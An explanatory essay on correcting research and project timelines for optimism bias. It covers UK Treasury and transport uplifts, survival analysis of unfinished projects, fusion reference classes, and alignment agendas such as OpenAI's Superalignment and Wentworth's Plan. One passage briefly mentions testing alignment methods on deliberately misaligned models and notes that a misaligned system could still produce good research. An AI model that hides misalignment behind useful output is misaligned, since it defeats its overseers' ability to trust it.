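Kahneman told Park in 2015 that the method tends to reduce deliberate bias as well as honest optimism, if independent agencies check the estimates. Flyvbjerg is less hopeful, because people who benefit from low estimates have no reason to want accurate ones. He also recommends independent reviews, as well as penalties for misleading forecasts. An independent reviewer can choose the class and the uplift, but must still start from the promoter's estimate.

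Honest planners create a similar difficulty when they have already corrected their own estimates. If the laboratory publishes its P50 of 26 months without explaining the calculation, an outsider might apply the 1.3 multiplier again and get 34 months. Before correcting a published date, a reader needs to know whether it already includes an allowance for past overruns.

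## Government uplifts for optimism about project duration

The British government expects officials to correct both their timetables and their budgets for optimism. Anyone seeking public money for a large project must follow the Green Book, HM Treasury's guidance on weighing the costs, benefits and risks of different options. Officials without good records of their own can use the standard percentage uplifts in HM Treasury's 2003 *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*.

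### The Mott MacDonald study

The percentages come from the *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which the Treasury commissioned from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Mott MacDonald looked at 80 British public projects from the previous 20 years and found enough information on 50. Each had cost more than £40 million in 2001 prices.

Mott MacDonald defined optimism bias as the actual figure minus the estimate, divided by the estimate, so a bias of 54 percent is an overrun ratio of 1.54. The measure includes delays and extra costs from every cause, not only optimism. On several occasions the consultants found evidence that officials had set a project's cost at whatever figure would win approval, a practice called strategic misrepresentation.

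The study measured schedule overruns using works duration, which covers design and construction after the government awards the contract. A project that starts two years late but then takes as long as planned therefore has a bias of zero. Mott MacDonald also measured the whole period from the business case onward but published no figures for it. Some projects had spent more than ten years in preparation, which made their delays look unrealistically small as percentages.

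The consultants sorted the projects into six types. "Standard" buildings include offices, prisons and general hospitals, while "non-standard" ones have difficult sites or unusual designs. The same distinction applies to civil engineering projects, such as roads and railways. The sixth type, outsourced services, has no works duration. The table gives the average overrun in works duration for conventionally funded projects, followed by the two percentages that appraisers now use.

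| Project type | Average recorded in the study | Upper uplift | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 34% | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 15% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development | 54% | 54% | 10% |

Many projects will exceed the "upper" figure, because for three of the five project types it is the average past overrun. It applies to estimates made at the outline business case, before the government has signed a contract, and HM Treasury warns that earlier estimates may need a larger uplift. The "lower" figure is the target for a well-managed project by contract award.

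The civil engineering figures involved more judgment. Standard projects, mostly roads, had overrun by more than non-standard ones, partly because of a single project with a major environmental problem, but Mott MacDonald recommended a larger uplift for non-standard projects. It says it allowed for recent improvements in project management, but improvements can't explain raising the non-standard figure from 15 to 25 percent.

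### The category nearest to research

The equipment and development category covers manufactured equipment, new software and systems, and "leading edge" projects. One example in the study was a telecommunications network for the Ministry of Defence. This category had the longest delays, and Mott MacDonald thinks that is because its requirements are harder to define than a building's.

The 54 percent figure is shaky. Mott MacDonald had less information on equipment and development projects than on construction, and one project greatly inflated the category's average cost overrun, to 214 percent. Privately financed equipment projects overran their works duration by only 28 percent, though the firm measured their overrun from a later, more detailed business case.

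In a footnote to the study, Mott MacDonald also tells readers not to apply the guidance directly to projects with a large element of research, because a project that depends on developing new technology may never deliver and has a high risk of abandonment. No percentage added to a schedule can represent that risk. The Treasury left this warning out of its guidance, so an official who reads only the Treasury's version could easily apply the 54 percent to a research program.

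### Reducing the uplift

Appraisers start with the upper figure and reduce it for each cause of delay that the project has under control. HM Treasury lists the causes for each project type, with each one's share of the past overrun. The appraiser gives each cause a mitigation factor between 0 (not managed) and 1 (fully managed). An independent reviewer should check the evidence before the appraiser reduces the uplift.

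Suppose a department expects a development project to take 36 months. With the full uplift, the forecast is 36 × 1.54, or 55.4 months. The department then shows that it has a simple contract and an experienced contractor, and that it has done about half the work needed on its business case and background research. The shares below come from the Treasury, but the mitigation factors are invented for this example.

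| Cause of delay | Share of the uplift | Mitigation factor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of innovation | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Inadequate business case | 20% | 0.5 | 10% |
| Technology | 19% | 0 | 0 |
| Complex contract | 13% | 1 | 13% |
| Poor contractor capabilities | 11% | 1 | 11% |
| Environmental impact | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Poor project intelligence | 4% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Legislation and regulations | 4% | 0 | 0 |
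| **Total** | **100%** | | **36%** |

The department has dealt with 36 percent of the uplift, so 64 percent remains. The new uplift is 0.64 × 54, or 34.6 percent, and the forecast falls to 48.4 months.

If the department claimed a mitigation factor of 1 for every cause, the formula would remove the uplift. The Treasury calls the lower figure of 10 percent (39.6 months) a level to aim for and notes that lower values are possible, though people sometimes treat it as a floor. Few innovative projects should get near 10 percent, because innovation and technology make up 39 percent of the uplift. A team that has resolved neither cannot justify an uplift below 21 percent (43.6 months).

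The mitigation factors are the weak point because nobody has a way to measure them. In the Treasury's example, a specialist hospital project gets the full mitigation factor of 1.0 for contractor capabilities by considering only contractors that have delivered such a project before. The rule is sensible, but experienced contractors also finish late. The shares of an overrun attributed to each cause are imprecise as well, because they come from interviews in which people divided up the blame. Mott MacDonald acknowledges that this took a large degree of judgment.

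The procedure also does not account for merge delay. If an unproven component and a missing specification would each hold up a project for the same six months, fixing only one saves no time, but the formula still shortens the forecast.

### The Department for Transport's update

The Department for Transport has its own uplifts, derived from reference classes of finished projects. The first set, in Flyvbjerg's *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), covered only costs. The department later hired a consultancy, Oxford Global Projects, to expand the data and add schedules, and the results appeared in its report *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020).

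The schedule data cover 1,977 projects worldwide, about two thirds of them in IT, but are much sparser than the cost data. For roads, the consultants had costs for 977 projects and schedules for 340. They measured time from business case approval to the opening date, so their figures include delays before construction, which works duration excludes.

In the table, the three percentages in each group are for the strategic outline business case (the earliest), the outline case, and the full case, when the government decides whether to build.

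| Project type | Projects | P50 uplift, all stages | Average uplift by stage | P80 uplift by stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 31, 33, 28% | 73, 78, 61% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 23, 25, 20% | 69, 74, 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 20, 22, 17% | 52, 57, 40% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 35, 37, 32% | 80, 85, 68% |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 31, 32, 28% | 70, 70, 58% |
| Trains and other rolling stock | 20 | 0% | 7, 9, 4% | 12, 17, 0% |
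| IT, British projects only | 36 | 51% | 81, 83, 78% | 152, 157, 140% |

The typical IT project in the worldwide sample finished on time, but one in five ran at least 58 percent over the schedule in its full business case. The averages leave out the most extreme 5 percent of projects at each end, so they will be too low if a few projects run very late.

The P50 uplift doesn't change between stages. Oxford Global Projects suggests that planners anchor on their early estimates and barely adjust them, while a minority of projects change scope and account for the difference in the P80s. However, the stage figures look more like a general adjustment than measurements of each project type. For nearly every type, going from the full case back to the outline case adds exactly 5 points to the average and 17 to the P80. Oddly, the earliest estimates also need slightly smaller uplifts than the outline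 ones. The differences between project types are probably more reliable than those between stages.

The 36 British IT projects with schedule data took an average of 78 percent longer than their full business cases had planned, although a larger sample of 171 went only 9 percent over budget. The sample of 36 is the only British schedule sample with at least 20 projects, the minimum the consultants consider adequate. They had schedules for only eight British rail projects and seven road projects, so they recommend the international figures instead.

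Because the 2004 guidance had no schedule uplifts, the only earlier official figures to compare with these are the Treasury's. At the outline stage, the average for roads is 25 percent, compared with the Treasury's 20 percent for standard civil engineering. For the 36-month development project, the three plausible uplifts give very different answers:

- 32 percent, from IT projects worldwide, gives 47.5 months.
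- 54 percent, from the Treasury's equipment and development category, gives 55.4 months.
- 83 percent, from British IT projects, gives 65.9 months.

Some of the gap arises because the Treasury's figure excludes delays before the works begin. The *Peer review of optimism bias research report* could not replicate the analysis behind the newer figures because the data are confidential.

### The rules in 2026

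HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the current edition, requires appraisers to increase their estimates of both duration and cost at the outset. They should base these increases on the average past errors of their own organisation or of similar public bodies. The generic percentages are for organisations without such evidence.

The new edition followed a review of the Green Book that mainly examined whether its rules disadvantaged places outside London and the south-east. The changes listed in HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) include shorter guidance and less emphasis on the ratio of benefits to costs, but none revises the optimism percentages. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), published in June, still refers readers to the old supplementary guidance. An official without her own data would therefore lengthen a development project's schedule in 2026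 by a percentage that Mott MacDonald calculated in 2002.

The June examples show a simpler way to reduce an uplift. A £100 million project starts with an uplift of £66 million. The team spends £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million, and the uplift falls to £36 million. The Treasury does this calculation only for cost, but the same arithmetic would apply to time. The 36-month project has an uplift of 19.4 months. If the team spends one month building a test rig that prevents a six-month delay, the uplift falls to 13.4 months and the forecast becomes 36 + 1 + 13.4, or 50.4 months.

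This method takes too much off the uplift unless the problem was certain to occur. The uplift is an average over past projects, only some of which had such problems. If the six-month delay had a 50 percent chance of happening, preventing it saves three months on average, so the uplift should fall by three months, giving a forecast of 53.4 months.

### Basic research

No government appears to publish a duration uplift for basic research. The Green Book mentions research and development when it discusses how many years of costs and benefits an appraisal should count, which is a different question from how late the work will be.

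The Treasury's categories describe work that a public body commissions, with a contract at the start and something to deliver at the end, so they fit the construction of a laboratory better than the research done in it. If they were used for research, a team could lower its uplift by claiming to have managed risks that hardly apply to it. For example, contracts, environmental impact and legislation account for 26 percent of the equipment and development uplift. A small theory group faces almost none of these risks, so it could mark all three as fully managed and cut its uplift from 54 to 40 percent without learning anything more about whether its main idea works.

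A research funder could still use the Green Book's preferred method, which is to measure its own past errors, if it kept a dated estimate for every project, including those it abandoned.

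## Whether engineering overrun figures apply to open-ended research

There is no official uplift for basic research, so anyone correcting a research timeline has to use engineering figures or find a laboratory with its own records. Whether it is reasonable to use engineering figures depends on why projects run late and what counts as finishing one.

### The case for borrowing

Most causes of delay don't depend on what people are building. Researchers can be as optimistic about their own plans as students are, and competition for research funding creates the same selection effects and incentives as competition for public works.

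Planners often reply that their project is different. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) calls this uniqueness bias and reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers. Some of those projects may have been unusual, which would explain both the managers' opinion and the poor results. Even so, a research group's belief that nobody has done anything similar is not a good reason to ignore delays in other projects.

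Engineering overrun figures may be too low for research, because overruns tend to grow with novelty. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compares the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programs, grouped by the average readiness of their technology at the start.

| Readiness level at the start | Meaning | Average schedule overrun | Overrun ratio |
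|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | 78% | 1.78 |
| 5 | Components work in realistic conditions | 57% | 1.57 |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | 20% | 1.20 |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | 19% | 1.19 |
| 8 | The finished system has passed its flight tests | 7% | 1.07 |

Open-ended research usually starts below technology readiness level 4. Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to the average schedule overrun at each level. Extending it to level 1, where scientists have only observed the basic principles, gives an average overrun of about 470 percent. That figure is little better than a guess, because the data stop at level 4 and each level contains only about six programs. Overruns were larger on average and more varied at lower levels, but at least one program at every level studied finished almost exactly on schedule.

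It is also unclear which engineering figure should serve as the lower limit. According to the National Infrastructure Commission's technical annex on nuclear power reference classes, 121 pressurised water reactors, a common type of nuclear plant, overran their schedules by 61 percent on average. That is slightly more than the NASA programs that started at level 5, even though companies have been building such reactors since the 1950s. Similarly, routine projects at one of Mansfield's drug companies ran later than novel projects at the other. The lower-limit argument therefore works best within a single organisation or field. If a laboratory's routine projects run at a ratio of 1.5, its exploratory ones will probably average more.

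### Deciding when research is finished

A bridge is finished when traffic can cross it, but research questions often lack such a test, and researchers can change the question. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks compute, moved away from its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer those networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team now focuses on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety problem. Nanda, who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

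Suppose a team plans to reverse-engineer a model in three years, changes its goal after two, and meets the new goal a year later. If we count the new goal as the finish, the overrun ratio is 1.0 and the team appears to have finished on schedule. If we keep the original goal, there is no ratio because the team never met that goal, and a sensible change of direction looks like a failure.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh criticizes the pivot and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. A project's delay can be measured only if the project has something like a metric. "Identify the planted goal in nine out of ten test models" has an obvious finish, whereas "understand how the model plans" does not. But a team that chooses the first goal can pass the test without learning what it wanted to know.

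Engineering projects also change their goals. The Los Angeles Blue Line gained safer crossings, and ITER's first operation now requires a more complete machine than it did in 2006. But the Blue Line still had to carry passengers, whereas a research group can replace its whole question. Overrun ratios from engineering are therefore usable only for research in which the group writes down what counts as finished and keeps to that definition.

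### Research that never succeeds, or ends early

If a project has any chance of never finishing, its expected duration is infinite, and so is its expected overrun ratio. This seems to rule out an average uplift for research, and strictly it rules one out for engineering too, because engineers also abandon projects. Published engineering averages are finite because they leave out cancelled work.

As with the curriculum teams, a median can still be calculated when some projects never finish, as long as more than half do, which rules out fields where most lines of research fail.

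Research can also end much sooner than planned. A group might allow three years to show that a safety method works and find a fatal counterexample in the second month. The project then ends with an overrun ratio of about 0.06 and no working method. Averaging such cases with the successes would make working methods seem to arrive sooner than they do. Anyone collecting research ratios should record whether each project achieved its goal or showed that the goal was impossible.

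### Ten projects and a survival curve

Censoring means that some final durations are missing because projects are unfinished, cancelled or redefined. Suppose a funder supports ten projects, each planned to take 3 years. Six finish, after 3, 4, 4.5, 5, 5 and 5.5 years, so they take 1.5 times as long as planned on average. The funder abandons the other four at year 6.

Only three of the ten projects planned for 3 years had finished by 4.5 years, which is how long someone told only the 1.5 ratio would expect the next one to take. Half had finished by 5 years, so the P50 ratio is 1.67. There is no P80 because fewer than eight finished.

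A survival curve uses all ten projects. It gives the share that is still unfinished at each date.

| Year | Projects still running just before | Finish at this date | Share unfinished afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4.5 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 50% |
| 5.5 | 5 | 1 | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 0 (four abandoned) | 40% |

Each figure in the last column is the one above it multiplied by the fraction of running projects that did not finish. At year 4, for example, eight of the nine running projects continued, so the figure is 90 × 8/9, or 80 percent. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) explains using medical data.

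With complete records, the method gives the same result as simple counting. It is more useful when some projects are still running. Suppose two of the four unfinished projects had started late and were only 3.5 years old when the funder collected the data. They count as running at year 3 and then leave the calculation, so the project that finishes at year 4 is one of seven instead of one of nine. The curve then ends with 26 percent unfinished, compared with 40 percent if both projects were treated as failures.

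Abandoned projects cannot be removed from the calculation in the same way. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that projects that drop out had the same chance of finishing as those that stayed, but people tend to abandon projects that are going badly. If the funder had abandoned the four at year 2, before any project had finished, the method would ignore them from then on. The other six all finished, so the curve would wrongly show every project finishing within 5.5 years. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have interpreted such estimates as describing an ideal world in which the competing event does not exist.

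Satagopan and colleagues recommend cumulative incidence, which treats abandonment as a separate outcome and keeps abandoned projects in the total. If 60 percent of projects finish and 40 percent are abandoned, the final estimates are 60 and 40 percent, whether the funder gave up at year 2 or year 6.

We can still calculate an average if we set a time limit. Over their first six years, the ten projects spent an average of 5.1 years unfinished, counting each abandoned project as six years. This measure is called the restricted mean, and *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) uses it with a limit of 15 years. The restricted mean is good for comparing groups of projects, but it doesn't predict when any of them will finish.

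Software researchers use survival curves mainly to study how long projects stay active. In *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (2022), about 62 percent of the projects had no observed end, and the analysis included them. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) followed 27 tools, 22 of which had gone 180 days without a code change. Some of those tools may have been finished rather than abandoned, so these curves don't measure how long research takes to succeed.

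### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics comes closer, because mathematicians often know when a question was posed and when it was settled. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) took 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open.

An estimate in New Scientist, based on only 18 solved problems, gave about a 50 percent chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In response, Hisano and Sornette included conjectures that were still open and fitted a constant 1 percent chance of proof per year, which implies an average wait of 100 years and a median of about 69. They put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41 percent.

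Even that figure looks too high. It matches the chance of settling a conjecture within 53 years, the full period from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 years. At 1 percent per year, the chance of a proof in the remaining 12 years was only about 11 percent. No proof had been found by the end of 2024.

Hisano and Sornette doubted that their data could support firm conclusions. The number of mathematicians has grown enormously, and their list of conjectures probably omits many that took only a few years or decades to settle. A wait of 100 years is therefore weak evidence about ordinary research questions. Forecasts for a research agenda should instead take account of how long people have already tried, without success, to answer the question.

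### Fusion's mixed reference class

Engineers planning fusion power plants have no direct precedent on which to base forecasts. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) describes how programs assemble a mixed reference class from fission plants, large scientific facilities such as ITER and CERN, space missions and major transport projects. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether risks transfer between these fields but call the approach the only pragmatic one at present.

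In *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to Fusion power plant cost estimates*, Brown, Lux and Cowan use STEP, a prototype fusion plant that the UK Atomic Energy Authority is developing, as their main example. They report that its reference class contains more than 250 projects worth over $600 billion, but the resulting P50 overruns for cost and time are confidential. A separate check on a few public projects gave a cost uplift of 118 percent. That figure may be too high, because the paper also says the cost of Crossrail, a London railway, rose by 128 percent from £14.8 billion to £18.9 billion, when the increase is 28 percent. If the 118 percent reflects the same error, the real uplift is 18 percent.

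Using a mixed class means assuming that projects of similar novelty and complexity overrun by similar proportions, whatever the technology. Kahneman and Tversky suggested much the same about development projects. Even if this is right, the forecast depends on the mix of projects, and no rule determines the right proportions. Taking the nuclear average of 61 percent and the British transport department's 25 percent for roads, a class split evenly between the two gives an overrun of 43 percent, while a class with four reactors for every road gives 54 percent. For a ten-year plan, that is a difference of about a year.

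Estimates from a comparable project stage are also hard to find. Woodruff and colleagues say that public data often include only the estimate at the final investment decision and the final cost. An uplift based on such data will usually be too small for a plant that exists only as a concept.

Finally, the method assumes that the plant will work. Engineers already knew how to build most things in the class, at least in principle. The National Compact Stellarator Experiment, an American fusion device, was never completed because its costs rose far above early estimates that outside experts had checked. The increase came partly from manufacturing, which needed much more rework than anyone had expected. An uplift based on finished projects would not have accounted for this outcome.

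Specialists disagree about how widely reference class forecasting applies. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), it does not apply to radically different nuclear designs. In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), planners may adjust the uplift if their project is riskier than others in its reference class. This adjustment is reasonable for a plant that is only harder to build, but if the physics might not work, planners need a separate estimate of the probability of failure.

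### Which parts of an alignment agenda resemble engineering

An alignment agenda usually mixes both kinds of work, so a single uplift for the whole agenda is a mistake.

| Part of the agenda | What counts as finished | Closest record |
|---|---|---|
| Building an evaluation for a behaviour that researchers can already define | The evaluation runs and gives repeatable results | Software projects |
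| Scaling a known method to a larger model | The method meets a stated target on that model | Industrial development projects |
| Turning a promising experiment into a dependable tool | The tool meets a reliability target | Projects that start with immature technology |
| Finding out whether a concept is sound | Often unclear | Research lines, including abandoned ones |

The boundary between engineering and research can shift during a project. If a method that works on a small model fails on a larger one for reasons nobody understands, scaling it becomes a research question. Google DeepMind distinguishes focused projects, which aim at a proxy task from the start, from exploratory ones, which it advises researchers to time-box. A time-boxed exploration ends on schedule whatever it finds, so its ratio of actual to planned time is always 1.0 and is not evidence that the next question will be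 easy.

When research aims to find out whether a concept is sound, even the scale of the effort may be unknown. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that anyone could have planned the most important breakthroughs in advance. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt proposes handling this degree of uncertainty by spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude.

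Suppose an idea might need anywhere from 1 to 1,000 person-years, and is equally likely to need 1 to 10, 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. If a team has already spent 10 person-years without success, it has only about a 15 percent chance of succeeding within the next 10. The range is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the problem has a solution.

The engineering parts of a research project still help with forecasting because they set a minimum for the whole project. In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt considers a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part. The total can never be less than the predictable part. If a research agenda is expected to need two years of evaluation-building after its main idea works, engineering records can be used to correct that estimate. The corrected figure covers only the time from the breakthrough to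 the finished evaluation, so the date of the breakthrough needs a separate forecast.

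## Whether researchers' optimism about their own agendas has been measured

Nobody appears to have measured how optimistic alignment researchers are about their own agendas. Several have published dates for their work, but most of those dates are targets, and some have not arrived yet. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that people may neglect how often similar attempts have succeeded when they estimate when safe artificial general intelligence (AI that exceeds the average person's abilities in nearly every domain) will arrive. The paper is a literature review, so it offers this as an idea to test. The closest measurements come from machine learning researchers who predicted what would happen to their own papers.

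### What a measurement would need

To measure their optimism about their own agendas, researchers would have to write down a P50 date, one they think they have a 50% chance of meeting, before starting the work. They would preferably do this in private, because a public date may be a promise or a bid for funding. They would also have to write down a result that someone outside the team could check.

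The sample should include every agenda that started in a given period, even those that people quietly dropped. Catalogues of the field would help. For example, one online catalogue's entry for *Natural abstractions* names some of the people working on that agenda, estimates its staff at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents, and lists their outputs. Someone could take every entry from a single year, ask each team when it expects to finish, and later check whether it did.

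The study would also need enough finished cases. Suppose overrun ratios follow a lognormal distribution with a log-standard deviation of 0.6, as in the earlier ten-task example. With n forecasts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the median ratio extends 1.96 × 0.6 ÷ √n on either side of the estimate on the log scale. Estimating the median to within 25 percent requires a margin of at most ln 1.25, or 0.223, which takes (1.96 × 0.6 ÷ 0.223)², or about 28, forecasts.

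A study of five forecasts could estimate the ratio only to within a factor of 1.7. If the typical ratio in the study were 1.5, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.5, so the researchers might be slightly pessimistic. If the true ratio were 1.5, a study would need about 18 forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias. These figures hold only if the projects are independent. Ten forecasts from one laboratory that lost its funding would be much less informative than ten from different laboratories.

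A simpler test is to count how many teams meet their P50 dates. If 20 teams each gave a date and only five met theirs, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because teams with accurate medians would do that badly only about 2 percent of the time. This test works even when some projects never finish, because they still count as misses, but it doesn't measure how late the projects were.

Having colleagues forecast the same agendas would show whether researchers are optimistic about their own work in particular, as Buehler's students were, or about the whole field.

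### Authors' predictions about their own papers

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, report a survey from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. A few days after the submission deadline, the organisers asked authors how likely the conference was to accept each of their papers. They noted in the question that about 21 percent of submissions had been accepted over the previous four years. They received 9,907 answers about 6,278 papers. The median answer was 70 percent, but the conference accepted 25.8 percent of submissions.

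Like Seymour Fox in the curriculum project, these authors knew the record of similar cases but gave a far more optimistic estimate for their own. More than one in twenty said they were certain to succeed.

Authors' estimates of up to 35 percent matched the actual acceptance rates quite well. Above that, a higher estimate did not mean a higher chance of acceptance, and papers whose authors said 90 percent were accepted about as often as papers whose authors said 50. Dividing every estimate by three would correct the typical author but would turn an accurate 30 percent into 10. Similarly, a single uplift for all research timelines could make the timelines of the few researchers who are already realistic too long.

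Experience helped only a little. Rastogi and colleagues scored the predictions by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower scores are better. Authors senior enough to be invited to oversee the conference's reviewers scored 0.33, and those invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36. Both groups did better than authors with neither role, but worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent for every paper.

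The survey received only 27 percent of the possible answers. Of those it received, 27 percent concerned papers that the conference later accepted, which is close to the overall acceptance rate, so the answers did not come mainly from authors with weak papers. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that authors who feared that reviewers would see their answers had a reason to exaggerate. The organisers had promised to keep the answers from reviewers and co-authors, but some authors may not have believed them.

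Review decisions also depend partly on luck. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) describes an experiment at the same conference in which the organisers sent some papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23 percent of them. This randomness makes individual results hard to predict, but it does not justify high predictions, because an author who understood it would have moved her answer closer to 21 percent.

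Other surveys add little evidence. At an Australasian engineering education conference, three quarters of the authors who responded rated their papers above the reviewers' average, and senior authors were no more accurate than junior ones. In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), authors at another large machine learning conference ranked their own papers, but optimism cannot be measured from these rankings because an author who overrates all her papers equally will still put them in the right order.

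The NeurIPS result is strong evidence that AI researchers can be badly overconfident about their own work, but it does not show that their projects take three times as long as they expect. A conference has limited places, so an author can be right that her paper is good and still forget how many other good papers it has to beat. That mistake would not carry over to alignment agendas, which do not compete for a fixed number of successes.

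### Predicting success and predicting time

Without such competition, researchers can be much better at predicting success. Staff at the over-the-counter drug company Mansfield studied knew roughly how many of their projects would work but were far too optimistic about when. A survey that asked alignment researchers only whether their agendas would succeed could therefore miss a large error in their timelines.

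People may also be less optimistic about their field than about their own projects. Around 2012 the economist Robin Hanson informally asked AI researchers what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfields had covered in the previous 20 years. Most said about 5 to 10 percent. Hanson extrapolated that the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years at that rate, but the researchers themselves were describing past progress, not making forecasts.

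### OpenAI's four-year goal

The best-known target date in alignment research comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a new team with the goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

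This was a target, which OpenAI called incredibly ambitious. OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed and gave no probability. Its reasons for optimism included promising results in preliminary experiments and better ways to measure progress. But these reasons concerned the project itself, and the announcement included no comparison with earlier attempts to solve a scientific problem by a deadline.

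The announcement defined success more clearly than most agendas do. A footnote said that solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community, but the announcement did not say how many people had to agree. It described the goal first as solving the problem of steering and controlling superintelligent AI, and later as solving only the problem's core technical challenges, which could still leave years of engineering to do.

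OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The goal was partly conditional, and by his account OpenAI did not fully meet the condition, so the team's end is poor evidence about how long the research would have taken. The four-year deadline is July 2027, so the goal is not yet late.

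In August 2026 Anthropic, which Leike joined soon after leaving OpenAI, presented its own automated alignment researchers. These could count towards the first step of OpenAI's plan, which was to build an automated alignment researcher. How much they count depends on what they can do alone. Besides running experiments that a person has designed, an alignment researcher has to choose the question and notice when a good score is misleading.

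OpenAI's plan also required evidence that the automated researcher was aligned. The team intended to search automatically for problematic behaviour and to test its methods on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Useful research output would not show that the researcher was aligned, since a misaligned system could also do good experiments. Even a trustworthy automated researcher would still have to solve the main problem. Anthropic's systems can therefore meet an intermediate goal at most, and they do not show whether OpenAI's team judged its schedule well.

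### Wentworth's plan

In *The Plan* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed to clear up basic confusions about what agents are, then build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working before AGI arrived, and his median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

Much of the work concerns natural abstractions, which are high-level concepts, such as "tree", that many kinds of mind would form because of how the world is structured. Wentworth wanted a reliable way to find these concepts inside an AI, and he expected, or hoped, to have efficient algorithms for this ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. He also expected alignment research to have a workable paradigm, with an agreed set of questions and tools, in about five years.

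A year later, in his 2022 update to *The Plan*, he said he had privately expected the work to take eight years, three for the theory and five to make it work in practice. His public odds were more cautious because he had allowed for the planning fallacy. If his median for finishing the plan was no later than his median for AGI, that allowance lengthened his estimate from eight years to at most 10 to 15.

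He made a similar correction to his emergency plan. He thought he could put together a makeshift solution in less than a year if AGI were imminent, but he allowed 18 to 24 months. Adding a standard uplift to his published figures would therefore correct them twice.

The 2022 update also shows why a forecast needs a checkable outcome. Wentworth's gut feeling was that progress matched the eight-year estimate or was slightly ahead of it, yet he wrote that the algorithms he had hoped for by mid-2022 "basically didn't happen". An attempt to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world, had failed, though a more limited experiment on an image-generating network had gone well. He had also spent more time than planned on conferences and on training other researchers. Theory had gone faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He called this a possible warning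 sign that the theory was losing touch with reality.

Wentworth also changed his target, which was originally for an AI to learn human values in full. In 2022 he decided that researchers should first find out which goals an AI's internal concepts could express, and then choose among them. The 2023 version of *The Plan* describes using interpretability to find a suitable goal inside the AI and then redirecting the AI towards it. Wentworth says that he works on obstacles common to many plans, so the new target did not alter his daily research. He had a good reason to change the target, but the change makes his original eight-year estimate harder to score.

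In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and a colleague, David Lorell, spent three to four months trying to build an image editor from the theory. It did not work well, and they learned little from the failure. By the end of 2024, he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on a paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50 percent. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he said the main task was to find the next foothold for the theory, and the search was wide open. One commenter thought his progress was slow given how close he had said he was.

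A careful forecaster should make updates like these when the news is bad, so they do not prove that the first forecast was biased. In 2022 Wentworth had also guessed, with 40 percent confidence, that the field would converge within one or two years on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Forecasts made with 40 percent confidence should fail more often than they succeed, so a miss there would not be a sign of optimism.

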